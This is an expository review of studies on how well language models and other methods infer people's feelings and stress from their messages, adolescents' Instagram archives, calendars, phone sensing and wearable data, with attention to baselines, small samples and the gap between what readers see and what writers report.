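Even a complete copy of someone's messages contains only what that person decided to write. Marta's feelings influenced many of the sentences in her archive, but so did her manager's rank, her sister's worries and her idea of how a competent coordinator sounds. To infer what she felt, a model has to account for all of these other influences.

### From a feeling to a message

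Suppose Marta is furious because her manager has brought the deadline for her report forward by two days. She may be too busy to notice how angry she is, or she may notice and keep it to herself. If she wants to tell someone, she has to choose whom to tell and find a tone that suits that person. To her manager she writes, "No problem, you'll have it on Tuesday." In the group chat she writes, "I love a surprise deadline." She writes nothing to her sister, who worries about her.

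Marta's two messages and her silence all come from the same anger. Someone reading only her work email would see a cooperative employee, and someone reading only her conversation with her sister would see an uneventful afternoon. She hides her anger because she wants to keep her job and doesn't want to spend the evening answering questions. The archive doesn't contain those reasons either. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *A-MBER* that a short, polite reply to an assistant can hide disappointment or guardedness, which a reader may recognise only by knowing what happened earlier.

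People also write feelings they don't have. "So sorry!" and "Can't wait!" are often just good manners, so emotion words are weaker evidence than they look. Programs that count them have further problems. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared five emotion dictionaries. One of them, VADER, has rules for telling "hardly annoyed" from "very annoyed", but its overall score builds on a sum over all the words in a text, so long texts drift towards an extreme. VADER gave the highest possible positive score to 99.2% of the conversation transcripts in the study, which were each about 2,800 words long.

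Language models rarely make mistakes that crude, but jokes are still hard for any reader to interpret. "I love a surprise deadline" is sarcastic if Marta hates surprises, and the chat may not show that she does. Affection is ambiguous as well. In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) predicted well-being from social media posts, and in their model, language about wanting closeness predicted lower well-being. They suggest that people may write more about closeness when they lack it. Their data covered only 30 people, and outside readers supplied the well-being scores, but the suggestion is plausible enough to make affectionate messages doubtful evidence of a full social life.

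Silence is even harder to interpret. A week without messages to her sister could mean that Marta has withdrawn, or that the two of them are on holiday together. An archive also doesn't include the messages she typed and deleted.

### Comparing readers with writers

Outside readers labelled most of the text datasets used to train and test emotion recognition, so a model can match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the writers' emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts from the past year, 729 in total, and select the emotions each post expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts. Three of these readers matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and the other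 three differed in at least two of these.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If an author and a reader each label one post in ten as "joy" at random, they will agree on 82% of posts, mostly because neither used the label. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or .44. Across emotions, Li and colleagues found values from 0 to .45 for both human readers and models.

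The models did better than the people overall. On average across emotions, they found 50% of the labels the authors chose, compared with 29% for readers who resembled the author and 24% for those who didn't. But only 38% of the labels the models assigned were correct, the same as for readers who resembled the author, so the models found more because they named more emotions. The scoring may also have favoured them. A label counted only if most members of a group chose it, and the models agreed with one another more than the people did, so the vote would have removed fewer of their labels. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made hardly any difference.

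Readers of all kinds were good at identifying an author's feelings when a post contained words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with a post that introduced a pet ("Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove."), which its author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Many other authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Some may have used emotional words out of habit, and some may have filled in the questionnaire carelessly. The researchers kept even the labels that looked careless, because no outsider can verify what an author felt.

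Authors labelled what their posts expressed, up to a year after writing them. They might have answered differently if asked how they felt at the time. Marta could truthfully label her joke in the group chat "amusement" and remember being furious when she wrote it. The disagreement in this study therefore arose even though nobody was asked about feelings they had left out of their posts.

Speech provides better evidence about feelings at the time. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and activation (how calm or excited). The study compared ratings using a version of correlation that also penalises guesses that are too high or too low overall. Outside listeners agreed with the speakers at .35 for valence and −.18 for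 activation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which read only the transcripts, reached .34 and .04. The model was about as good as human listeners at judging how pleasant a speaker's feelings were, and neither could judge how excited the speaker was.

Listeners and speakers agreed much more closely in another set of recordings, at .78 for valence. Those conversations were acted, and the speakers watched themselves on video before giving their ratings. Watching a recording puts speakers in an observer's position, so they may have rated how they looked rather than how they had felt.

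The gap also seemed to shrink when people talked about something important to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate how personally significant each two-minute talk was. Agreement between its guesses about valence and the speakers' own ratings was .8 for the most significant talks and near zero for the least significant. This could be because important topics produce very good and very bad feelings, which are easier to tell apart than mild ones. The researchers argue against this because significance and valence were almost uncorrelated. But they would also be almost uncorrelated if significant talks were sometimes very pleasant and sometimes very unpleasant, since the two would cancel out.

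### Whether anyone asked

Texts that people write to describe their feelings are much easier to interpret than those written for other reasons. The easiest case comes from a 2026 competition in which American service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words, and rated their own valence and arousal (another name for activation). *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used GPT-5.

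Munin and colleagues applied their dictionaries to three datasets. In one, people told stories about the best and worst events they were willing to share on camera. In another, people wrote about a time they had rejected someone. In the third, strangers got to know each other on a video call.

*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) came closest to studying everyday messaging. For two weeks, 60 mostly young adults in Belgium rated their emotions up to ten times a day. After each rating, an app asked them to record a voice note about what they had been doing and how it made them feel. A special keyboard also stored whatever they typed on their phones.

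| Study | Material | Method | Correlation with own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | GPT-5 | .67 (valence) |
| Munin and colleagues | Stories about very good and very bad events | Dictionaries | .51 to .64 (valence) |
| Carlier and colleagues | Voice notes and ordinary typing | Word counts, voice and typing features | Up to .25 |
| Munin and colleagues | Accounts of rejecting someone | Dictionaries | .07 to .20 (valence) |
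| Munin and colleagues | Conversations between strangers | Dictionaries | No consistent link |

The methods differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but two comparisons within studies support the same conclusion. Munin and colleagues' dictionaries worked well on stories that people had picked for their strong emotions and failed on ordinary conversation. In the Belgian study, the clearest links came from voice notes in which people had been asked to talk about their feelings, rather than from their typing. Munin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which speech prompted by researchers tracked people's feelings but text messages did not.

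The correlation of .67 is less impressive than it looks. It means that GPT-5's guesses and the workers' ratings shared about 45% of their variation (.67 squared), and this was an easy case. The workers had been asked how they felt, and nearly half of the texts in the training data were just lists of feeling words.

### Eighty adolescents and their Instagram messages

Ding and colleagues used private messages to friends, which people write without being asked to describe their feelings. The 80 participants were 12 to 18 years old and came from a larger American study of depression and suicide risk, which had deliberately recruited many young people at high risk. The participants downloaded their Instagram archives and donated them to the researchers. The archives held about 2.41 million direct messages, a little under a third of them written by the participants. Software removed names and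 other identifying details, and the researchers never read the messages.

The adolescents also filled in eight questionnaires about the past month, and ten language models predicted their answers. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so the researchers could run them on their own secure computers without sending private messages to a company. Each model made every prediction five times, and the researchers took the median.

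They prepared the evidence in four ways:

- **Raw messages.** The model read the month's messages in batches.
- **Notes.** A program selected 25 conversations, favouring long and recent ones in which the adolescent wrote a large share of the messages. The model condensed these into notes under fixed headings, such as comfort, arguments and tiredness, and answered from the notes.
- **Search by question.** A retrieval system looked for passages resembling the wording of the questionnaire.
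- **Search by everyday phrasing.** A model first worked out how people might mention the same thing in a chat. For a question about sleep, it might produce a template such as "someone can't sleep because they keep doing something". The retrieval system then searched for passages resembling these templates.

Searching by everyday phrasing worked best overall. These are its results, averaged over the ten models:

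| Subject of the questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82.0% | .38 | .92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | .31 | .95 |
| Hostility or exclusion by peers | 91.6% | .27 | 1.10 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | .05 | .50 |
| Social media and sleep | 73.9% | .05 | .74 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −.14 | .45 |
| Supportive messages from friends | 69.4% | −.22 | .58 |
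| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −.23 | .55 |

Closeness is again a poor guide to whether the models could tell the adolescents apart, which they did to some extent for the top three subjects and not at all for the other five. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that insults, exclusion and talk about mental health happen in the messages themselves, whereas whether someone feels that she belongs, or that social media is ruining her sleep, depends on how she judges her own experience.

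To see where predictions went wrong, the researchers studied 204 reasoning traces, the texts in which models work through a problem before answering. Half came from fairly accurate predictions and half from inaccurate ones. One inaccurate trace described friends listening to a participant and offering practical help, and the model predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4. The participant had reported 0. Another model treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum score of 7 for someone who had reported 2.

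Models also treated a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. One found no signs that a participant's use of social media caused anxiety or displaced other activities, so it predicted a score of 0 out of 4, but the participant had reported 3.33.

These examples show how models can go wrong, but not how often this kind of reasoning causes errors. Two annotators developed a scheme for coding every sentence in the traces, with one code for claims about a participant's feelings that went beyond the evidence. Such claims made up 0.76% of all codes in traces with inaccurate predictions and 0.69% in traces with accurate ones. These low percentages don't rule out the claims as a cause of errors, since a single unjustified step can make a prediction wrong, but the claims were almost as common when the predictions were accurate.

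### Support received and support felt

In their main example, Ding and colleagues argue that the models took received support as proof that people felt supported. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* explains that people's sense of being supported also depends on their personality and current distress. It also reports that people with strongly dependent attitudes felt worse after emotional support from a partner. *One Simple Question Predicts Well‐Being in Radiation Therapy* notes that obvious help can undermine a person's own efforts to cope, and that believing support is available predicts good health better than receiving it.

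*Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers*, a meta-analysis, found a medium-sized association between received and perceived support. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about .3 medium, which would mean that the two measures share 9% of their variation. If that figure held for adolescents, a model that counted every supportive message without error would still be a poor predictor of who felt supported.

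However, the support questionnaire in this study measures how often certain things happened in the past month, not whether the adolescents felt supported. One item is "A friend/follower posted or messaged me to help me through a problem," with answers from "never" to more than once a week. The participant who scored 0 had therefore reported that no friend or follower sent a helpful message all month, while the model found several.

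There are many possible reasons for this. The participant may have forgotten the messages or not regarded them as help. Someone who is depressed may remember a month as lonelier than it was. The model may also have misread the conversation. The questionnaire was about support received, so none of these explanations requires the model to have confused support received with support felt.

The opposite error may have a simpler explanation. In one case, a model predicted 0 and the participant reported 3.2. The model had identified several supportive exchanges but discounted most of them, for instance because they seemed casual. But the questionnaire also covered public posts and other platforms, so the participant may have been thinking of support that wasn't in the Instagram messages.

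The belonging questionnaire is a better test of felt support. Its items include "I felt like I belong among my friends/followers on social media" and one about feeling fortunate to have caring friends there. The models' predictions correlated with these answers at .05. In the traces about belonging, expressions of affection made up 45.7% of the evidence the models cited. This supports Ding and colleagues' conclusion that a model can detect affection between friends without being able to infer whether someone feels she belongs.

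The questionnaires also don't divide neatly into visible events and private judgments. The models did comparatively well on the discrimination questionnaire, which measures whether participants *felt* discriminated against, and badly on the support questionnaire, which is about events. How distinctive the evidence is may matter as much as whether it is visible. Racial slurs and insults about someone's weight are unusual, and people who receive them are more likely to report discrimination. Friendly words and offers of comfort occur in almost everyone's messages, so they do little to distinguish an adolescent who feels supported from one who doesn't. The people who receive the most comfort may even be the ones who need it most, which would explain a negative correlation.

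### Evidence the models missed and evidence that settles nothing

A model can fail because it never finds the relevant message, or because the messages it finds don't answer the question. Better searching helps only in the first case. Comparing Ding and colleagues' two retrieval methods can show whether better searching helps, because they differ only in the phrases they search for.

| Subject | Correlation, searching by question | Correlation, searching by everyday phrasing |
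|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | .18 | .38 |
| Discrimination | .12 | .31 |
| Hostility or exclusion by peers | .09 | .27 |
| Belonging | .00 | .05 |
| Social media and sleep | .04 | .05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | .11 | −.14 |
| Supportive messages from friends | −.16 | −.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −.13 | −.23 |

Better searching raised the top three correlations by about .2 each, barely changed those for belonging and sleep, and lowered the other three. For the top three, part of the problem had been finding the right messages. For the others, the models received passages that matched the topic more closely but still couldn't tell the participants apart.

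Both searches may have missed some relevant messages. For example, an adolescent might have written to a friend, "I don't feel like any of you actually like me", which would be strong evidence about belonging. The researchers don't know how common such messages were because they didn't read the archives, to protect participants' privacy. The results therefore suggest but don't prove that most of these archives contained no decisive evidence about belonging or sleep.

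A model can misinterpret even a highly relevant message if it confuses who is talking about whom. In one trace, the model combined a participant's replies to friends who had disclosed problems with several mentions of suicidal thoughts. It predicted 3.5 for how often the participant communicated about mental health, but the participant had reported 0. In accurate traces, the model distinguished the participant from other people. In one, it found remarks about race, weight and sexuality, and left out the one about sexuality because it concerned someone else.

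### How much weight the results can bear

Eighty people is a small sample for comparing correlations. By the standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about .18 to .55 for talking about mental health, from .09 to .50 for discrimination, and from −.42 to almost exactly 0 for supportive messages. The models' estimates of support may therefore be negatively correlated with the questionnaire scores or unrelated to them. The difference between the best and worst results is too large to be chance, but the exact order of the eight questionnaires could easily change in another sample. Of the participants, 84% were assigned female at birth and many had been at risk of suicide, so talk about mental health was probably more common in their messages than in those of other teenagers.

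The models read only part of the 2.41 million messages in the archives. The median archive covered about two years, but the researchers used only the 30 days before each participant filled in the questionnaires, to match the questionnaires. With retrieval, a model received at most 24 excerpts of roughly 1,300 characters for each questionnaire, or about ten pages of text. The input indicated that someone had sent a photo or a video, but not what it showed.

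A month is the right period for counting insults, but it is less suitable for the questionnaire on social comparison, which measures a general tendency with items such as "I never consider my situation in life relative to that of other people." Two years of messages might reveal such a habit where a month doesn't. Few of the questionnaires measure states that change from day to day, and none measures how participants felt at a particular moment. The study compares different people once, so it can't show whether a model would detect that one of them was having a bad week.

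High accuracy on questions about rare events can also be misleading. The models answered 84.6% of the questions about discrimination correctly. These are yes-or-no questions, and one asks about discrimination for being from another country, which probably applied to few participants. If 85% of the true answers were "no", a program that always answered "no" would do just as well. Ding and colleagues don't compare their models with such a program. The correlation of .31 is better evidence, since a program that gave everyone the same answer couldn't produce it.

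Finally, the instructions allowed a model to give no answer if the evidence was insufficient, but the researchers treated such responses as failed runs and took the median of the rest. If a model declined four times out of five and guessed once, its guess became the prediction. Declining would have been the right response to many of these questions, and the accuracy figures can't show how often the models did so.

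### Would a stronger model close the gap?

None of the ten models, which ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was among the strongest available in 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about who said what to whom, and might find hints that these models missed. It could also process a full two years of messages, along with the photos. Better retrieval alone doubled the correlation for talking about mental health, so there is little reason to think that .38 is the limit.

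Even the negative correlations may be useful. If adolescents who receive more comfort really do report less support, a model could learn this from enough confirmed answers and reverse its predictions, turning a correlation of −.22 into .22. The models in this study had no such answers to learn from and relied on the common assumption that people who receive support feel supported.

Some differences between people may leave no trace in their messages. Suppose 100 adolescents have friends who all comfort them in much the same way, but 60 feel supported and 40 don't. If nothing in their messages distinguishes the two groups, the best any model can do is guess "supported" every time and be wrong about 40 of them. A more capable model would do no better, and additional messages or photos would help only if they differed between the groups.

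Experiments with stronger models are consistent with a limit of this kind, but they don't establish where it is. In an early test for the emotion competition, Hryhoryeva and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in Ding and colleagues' study, with GPT-5. The correlation with people's own ratings rose from .63 to .67 for valence and from .35 to .36 for arousal, even though the texts were written to describe feelings and so gave a better model plenty of evidence to use. In the recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, the small gpt-oss-20b already judged valence about as well as human listeners did, which would be surprising if the model's intelligence were the main obstacle. However, GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and it may be possible to judge valence better than human listeners do.

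People's earlier ratings of their feelings were sometimes more useful than their writing. In another part of the competition, Hryhoryeva and colleagues predicted how a worker's rating would change from one entry to the next. Their best system used previous ratings and ignored the text. With a simpler method, the previous rating alone gave a correlation of .62 for valence, and adding text information reduced it to .43. Previous ratings help partly because someone who has just chosen the highest rating can only stay there or go down. Even so, text about a person's current feelings added little to forecasts of their next rating.

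A stronger model would therefore probably do better on communication about mental health, discrimination and hostility, where the evidence is in the messages and the remaining errors come partly from misreading them. For belonging and felt support, asking people directly is likely to help more. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could point out that several friends had offered help and ask the adolescent how that felt, instead of answering for her.

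## Calendars, phone use and wearable data as signs of stress

Marta can choose her words when she tells her manager that the new deadline is no problem, but her step count is recorded automatically. Phones, calendars and wearable devices record what people do, often without their noticing, such as when they unlock a screen, how many meetings they accept and how long they lie still at night. Researchers call the automatic collection of such data passive sensing.

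To infer stress from these records, a model has to work backwards from effects to causes. For example, stress keeps Marta awake, so she picks up her phone, which logs an unlock at 2:07 a.m. The model has to infer from the log that Marta picked up her phone, that she did so because she was awake, and that stress kept her awake, and it can be wrong at each step.

### Where the chain breaks

The first problem is that other causes leave the same record as stress. Marta may have been up at 2 a.m. because of a concert. Suppose she is stressed on one night in five, and uses her phone after 2 a.m. on half of those nights and on a quarter of the others. In 100 nights, she would have 10 late nights with stress and 20 without. Late phone use therefore raises the probability of stress from 20% to 33%, but a model that reported stress after every late night would be wrong two times out of three.

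People also react to stress differently, some by sleeping less and others by sleeping more. If half of a group sleeps an hour less when stressed and the other half an hour more, the average link between stress and sleep is zero, even though each person's sleep would help show when they are stressed. The same habit can also mean different things for the same person. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the link between phone use and anxiety depended on where people used their phones and varied from one year to the next.

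Phone data are usually noisy and incomplete, according to Sükei, Norbury and colleagues (2021) in *Predicting Emotional States Using Behavioral Markers Derived From Passively Sensed Data*. Random gaps only make a model less precise, but gaps that depend on the person's emotional state are worse, because someone who feels terrible may leave her phone in a drawer all weekend, and the log will look the same as if the battery had died.

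### A full calendar

Suppose Marta's calendar shows seven meetings on Thursday. She may be overloaded, with no time left for her report. She may be enjoying herself, because she proposed a new delivery route and arranged most of the meetings to get it started. Or five of the meetings may come from her team's shared calendar, and she will attend only the other two.

Better data, such as which invitations she accepted, could rule out the shared calendar. It would be much harder to tell whether Marta is overloaded or enthusiastic, since she would attend all seven meetings either way. She might even report stress in both cases. *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers* (Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes distress from "eustress", the stimulating kind of stress that can come with a promotion or an intense but positive meeting.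 A questionnaire that only asks how stressed people are may not separate the two. An empty calendar is no easier to interpret, because Marta may have cancelled everything to rest or because she couldn't face anyone.

A calendar is good evidence of appointments, and guesses about phone owners that cited calendar entries were among PRIVA-SEE's more accurate ones. There is far less evidence that a busy calendar or inbox predicts how stressed people say they are.

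Morshed and colleagues tested this most directly. For four weeks, 46 remote workers at a large technology company rated their stress about once an hour during the working day, giving 4,747 ratings. Software on their computers counted the emails they received and the people copied in, and recorded the number and length of their meetings, including accepted, tentative, cancelled and recurring ones. It also logged keyboard and mouse use, and estimated facial movements, heart rate and breathing from the webcam.

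Stress correlated at .55 with how demanding the workers said their work was at that moment. Felt demands therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in stress. The workers rated stress and demands on the same form, so a bad mood could have raised both ratings. A meeting count would probably predict stress less well, because it is only a rough substitute for felt demands.

Morshed and colleagues concluded that passive data can help detect stress, and that earlier data from the same worker is critical for a good model. This conclusion also covers webcam and keyboard data, so it doesn't establish that emails and meetings alone would be enough. When data was missing, for instance because a camera failed, the researchers filled in the worker's own median value if they had at least three days of data, and otherwise the median for everyone. This is a common solution, but it would make a worker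 who switched off her camera on a stressful afternoon appear to have had a typical one.

Studies of email have mostly measured stress without asking people to report it. In *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016), 40 employees of a corporate research division wore heart monitors for about two working weeks while software logged their computer use. Those who spent more time on email had higher stress. This finding appears to rest on the heart data, since the evening questionnaire asked about focus and productivity. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* also relied on heart data. The doctors who did the most inbox work after hours were stressed for 33% of their working time, compared with 18% and 22% in two other groups.

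Earlier studies found conflicting links between email use and reported stress. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* cites workplace studies in which people who spent more time on email felt more overloaded, and a year-long study of college students in which those who used email more were less stressed. Students at that time may have used email to keep in touch with friends and family.

Two experiments make it more plausible that email causes some stress. In one, employees' heart data indicated less stress when they went without email for five days. In the other, people reported more stress when researchers told them to check email as often as possible. Stress may also increase email, since an exhausted person answers late and then receives reminders. *Drowning in emails* tests these two explanations as competing hypotheses. There is little direct evidence that email or calendar load predicts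 reported stress, so a program that labels Marta stressed because she has seven meetings has little basis for doing so.

### StudentLife

Phone sensing has been studied for longer. Much of this research began with *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014), a study at Dartmouth College, a small American university. For ten weeks in the spring of 2013, 48 students from a programming class carried phones that recorded movement, location, light and sound. An app used darkness, silence, stillness and a locked screen to estimate how long they slept, usually to within about half an hour. It also detected nearby conversations without recording what anyone said. The students answered several short questions a day and filled in longer questionnaires before and after the term.

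| What the phone measured | Questionnaire | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations during the day | Stress, before term | −.52 |
| Length of conversations during the day | Stress, after term | −.40 |
| Sleep | Stress, before term | −.36 |
| Time spent moving | Loneliness, after term | −.39 |

Students who slept less and were around fewer conversations tended to report more stress. These correlations are larger than most of those for messages, but they are uncertain. Because there were only about 40 completed questionnaires, the 95% interval for the sleep correlation is wide, from roughly −.60 to −.05. The researchers also compared many phone measures with several questionnaires, which produces some high correlations by chance.

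The timing of the correlation is also odd. Students' sleep during the term correlated with the stress they had reported the day before the study began, but Wang and colleagues list no significant correlation with stress at the end of the term, by which time ten weeks of short nights should have had an effect. Perhaps students who are generally tense also generally sleep less. The correlation would then reflect differences between students rather than changes in any one student's stress during the term.

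The conversation measure is a limited proxy because the app couldn't identify speakers. It could only detect that the student was near people who were talking. Even after removing lectures, the researchers couldn't separate friendly chats from study groups. They suggested that students who work together make more progress and are therefore less stressed, which would make the number of conversations a sign of good study habits. They found no link between conversation and loneliness, perhaps because people can be lonely in company.

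Over the term, stress rose across the class while sleep and conversation declined. A model trained on these data could learn from the date alone that the last weeks are stressful for everyone. The phones also collected less data as the term went on. Of the 60 students who joined, seven dropped out of the study and five left the class. Wang and colleagues removed their data. If some of them left because they were struggling, the study lost some of the people a stress detector is meant to find. Of the remaining 48 students, 37 carried the study phone in addition to their own, and the researchers discarded data from days when the study phone seemed to have stayed in a student's room.

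### New people and new places

Many researchers followed this design, often with students. A later Dartmouth College study tracked about 200 students through four years of university. The GLOBEM project collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students in yearly ten-week studies. With several years of data, researchers could check whether a model trained on one group worked on the next.

Algorithms that detect depression from phone and wearable data mostly did not work well on datasets other than the one they learned from. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) compares many algorithms with a program that always gives the most common answer. The best depression detector beat this program by 38.2% when it learned from earlier data and predicted later data in the same dataset. On a different dataset, such detectors beat it by at most 7.2%, and methods designed specifically to transfer between datasets reached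 9.7%. The paper calls the results "still far from satisfactory for real-life deployment".

Part of the 38.2% may come from knowing a student's usual state rather than detecting changes in it. A model that has seen a student's earlier weeks can learn that the student is usually depressed and predict depression again, but it can't do this for someone new.

Studies of other emotional states and in other places had similar results. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) describes a study of mood in 678 people across eight countries, in which models performed poorly even on people from the country whose data they were trained on. Ji and colleagues cite work in which GPS data predicted depression substantially less well in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students.

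In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that most models had been trained on data from a single study, which followed similar people for a short time through one app. In the StudentLife study, for example, most students went to bed between midnight and 4 a.m. A model trained on them would treat a 2 a.m. bedtime as normal even for a baker who starts work at 4 a.m., for whom it would be very unusual.

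Some signal nevertheless carries over to new people. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) trained models on phone and watch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about how people felt at that moment. Beating chance is a modest standard, but models that had only memorised individuals' habits would not have met it.

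### Language models and the person's own average

A developer can describe someone's week to a language model and ask how the person feels without first giving it labelled examples, because its training text contains a great deal about sleep and stress. If older models did poorly on new people and places because they lacked general knowledge, a language model should do better.

In *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features*, an early study of ten Australian students, Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2024) turned each week of a student's phone data into a long written description of measures such as time at home, screen unlocks, typing and calls. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then estimated how often the student had felt each of ten emotions, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always").

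Without examples in the prompt, the model's answers were off by 1.65 points on average, and by 2.51 points for "afraid". Always answering 3 on the 1-to-5 scale would be off by at most 2 points, so the model's estimates of fear were worse than a constant answer that used no phone data. When the prompt included ten other weeks with the student's own answers, the average error fell to about 0.75.

The improvement could come simply from repeating a student's usual answers, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as learning how the student's behaviour relates to feelings. If a student answered "never afraid" in most of ten weeks, anyone who sees those answers can guess "never" again without the phone data. Testing whether the phone data added anything requires comparing the model's error with the error from always predicting the student's own average.

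In *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis* (Džubur and Pejović, 2025), twelve people, mostly students, installed an app. After five minutes of continuous phone use, the app asked them to rate how pleasant and how activated they felt, from −3 to 3. It also stored the text shown on screen during those minutes, mainly from apps such as Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, estimated their ratings from this text, using either a few earlier examples from the same person or written rules, for instance that positive language suggests a pleasant feeling.

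The person's own average was the best guess in 13 of 20 comparisons (ten people, two ratings each) and tied for best in two. The model's guess was better in the other five. The mean error for pleasantness across the ten people was 1.10 with their own average, 1.22 with the rules and 1.35 with examples.

Much of the text on a screen was written by strangers, and the app skipped messaging and banking apps by default to protect privacy. The correlation between how positive the text was and how pleasant people felt was only .14, and the text's intensity had no relation to how activated they felt. Someone in a good mood can read angry comments. Džubur and Pejović mention earlier studies that had more success with screen text, but these often used weekly or retrospective questionnaires rather than measuring feelings at one moment.

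Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *BALMS*, ran a much broader test with three existing collections of data. Language models had to predict the daily mood of students in Mongolia from their phones, the daily stress of 16 people with Fitbits, and the anxiety of GLOBEM's students. The researchers combined five models with four ways of handling the data:

- A prompt that listed the recent daily values.
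- A search for similar earlier days.
- A search that also covered parts of days and written summaries of each day.
- An agent that wrote and ran its own code to analyse the records.

They tested each combination with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Their baseline, which they call the mean predictor, used no sensor data and predicted the average answer from the training data for everyone.

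| Target | Error of the mean predictor | Lowest error of any language model | Combinations that beat the mean predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.58 | 0.41 | 9 of 40 |
| Stress | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3 of 40 |
| Anxiety | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 40 |

Only 12 of the 120 combinations did better than the mean predictor. The lowest errors also make performance look better than it would be in practice, because they are the best of 40 attempts and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. The improvement for mood looks substantial, but the one for stress is small and comes from 16 people.

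The mean predictor is also a weak baseline. Suppose Marta usually rates her stress 4 and a colleague usually rates his 2. The group average of 3 is then off by a point for both of them on most days. A model could easily beat it by inferring from their habits who is generally more stressed, even if it never detected a bad day. Each person's own average would be a harder baseline, because it would be right on ordinary days and a model could beat it only by identifying the unusual ones. Wu and colleagues don't make this comparison. However, they report only errors, so some of the models that did worse than the mean predictor may still have ranked people or days partly correctly.

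More data helped only under some conditions. Wu and colleagues found that one model's errors grew when its prompt included a longer history, but the error for stress fell by about 29% when a program searched the history for similar days instead. Using only the Fitbit summaries in GLOBEM, without the phone data, often gave equal or better results, probably because a language model can interpret "slept five hours" more easily than a column of raw measurements.

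Some errors occur when a model retrieves or calculates basic facts incorrectly, so its interpretation starts from wrong evidence. Tian, Wang and colleagues' *LifeAgentBench* (2026) tests models on factual questions about records of sleep, activity, diet and emotion, such as a person's average sleep on each day of the previous week. The best of 13 models answered 58.9% correctly when it had to work from the records in its prompt. Letting a model use programs to search the records and do the arithmetic improved the results considerably.

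The most favourable result comes from OAK-Mind, in which Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict whether a person's depression or anxiety had improved, stayed the same or worsened after at least 50 days. Working under several sets of instructions, the model first compared data from the two weeks before the first questionnaire with data from the two weeks before the second, separately for sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use. It then combined the four comparisons and predicted the person's answers to the second questionnaire. It had the person's answers to the first questionnaire but no labelled examples from anyone else.

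For depression in GLOBEM, the method was right for 56% of 124 people, about fourteen more people than always answering "the same" (45%). Earlier ways of prompting the same model were right for 29% to 34%. For anxiety, the method was right for 45%, about four more people than the constant answer (42%). In a second dataset with 40 people, it was right for about five more people than the constant answer on each measure.

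Always answering "the same" also never identifies anyone who gets worse, which is what a clinic would want to know. If each of the three outcomes counts equally, the constant answer scores 33%, while OAK-Mind scores 57% for depression and 43% for anxiety in GLOBEM. So the careful sequence of instructions does seem to help.

But some of the success may come from the first questionnaire. Scores run from 0 to 6, so someone who starts at 0 can't improve and someone at 6 can't get worse. People who start with an unusually high score also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. A program given only the first score could exploit both facts. Ji and colleagues did not compare OAK-Mind with such a program, and none of the reduced versions they tested left out the sensor data, so it is unclear how many of the extra correct answers came from the phone and watch data.

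None of these studies used the strongest models now available, but even a stronger model would need some way to learn what a short night's sleep means for a particular person.

### A chatbot with access to a ring

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that talks with people about their stress and has access to their data from a sensor ring. Thirty adults from a university community wore an Oura ring, which tracks sleep, heart rate and activity, and chatted with the system every other day for four weeks. Another thirty had no ring and used a chatbot with access only to their earlier conversations. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and suggested exercises such as slow breathing.

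Before each conversation, a program compared the previous day's measurements with the wearer's average so far and described the changes in plain sentences. The model then wrote a cautious summary of what they might mean. The model was instructed to base its advice mainly on these changes, but to put the wearer's own account first whenever the two conflicted.

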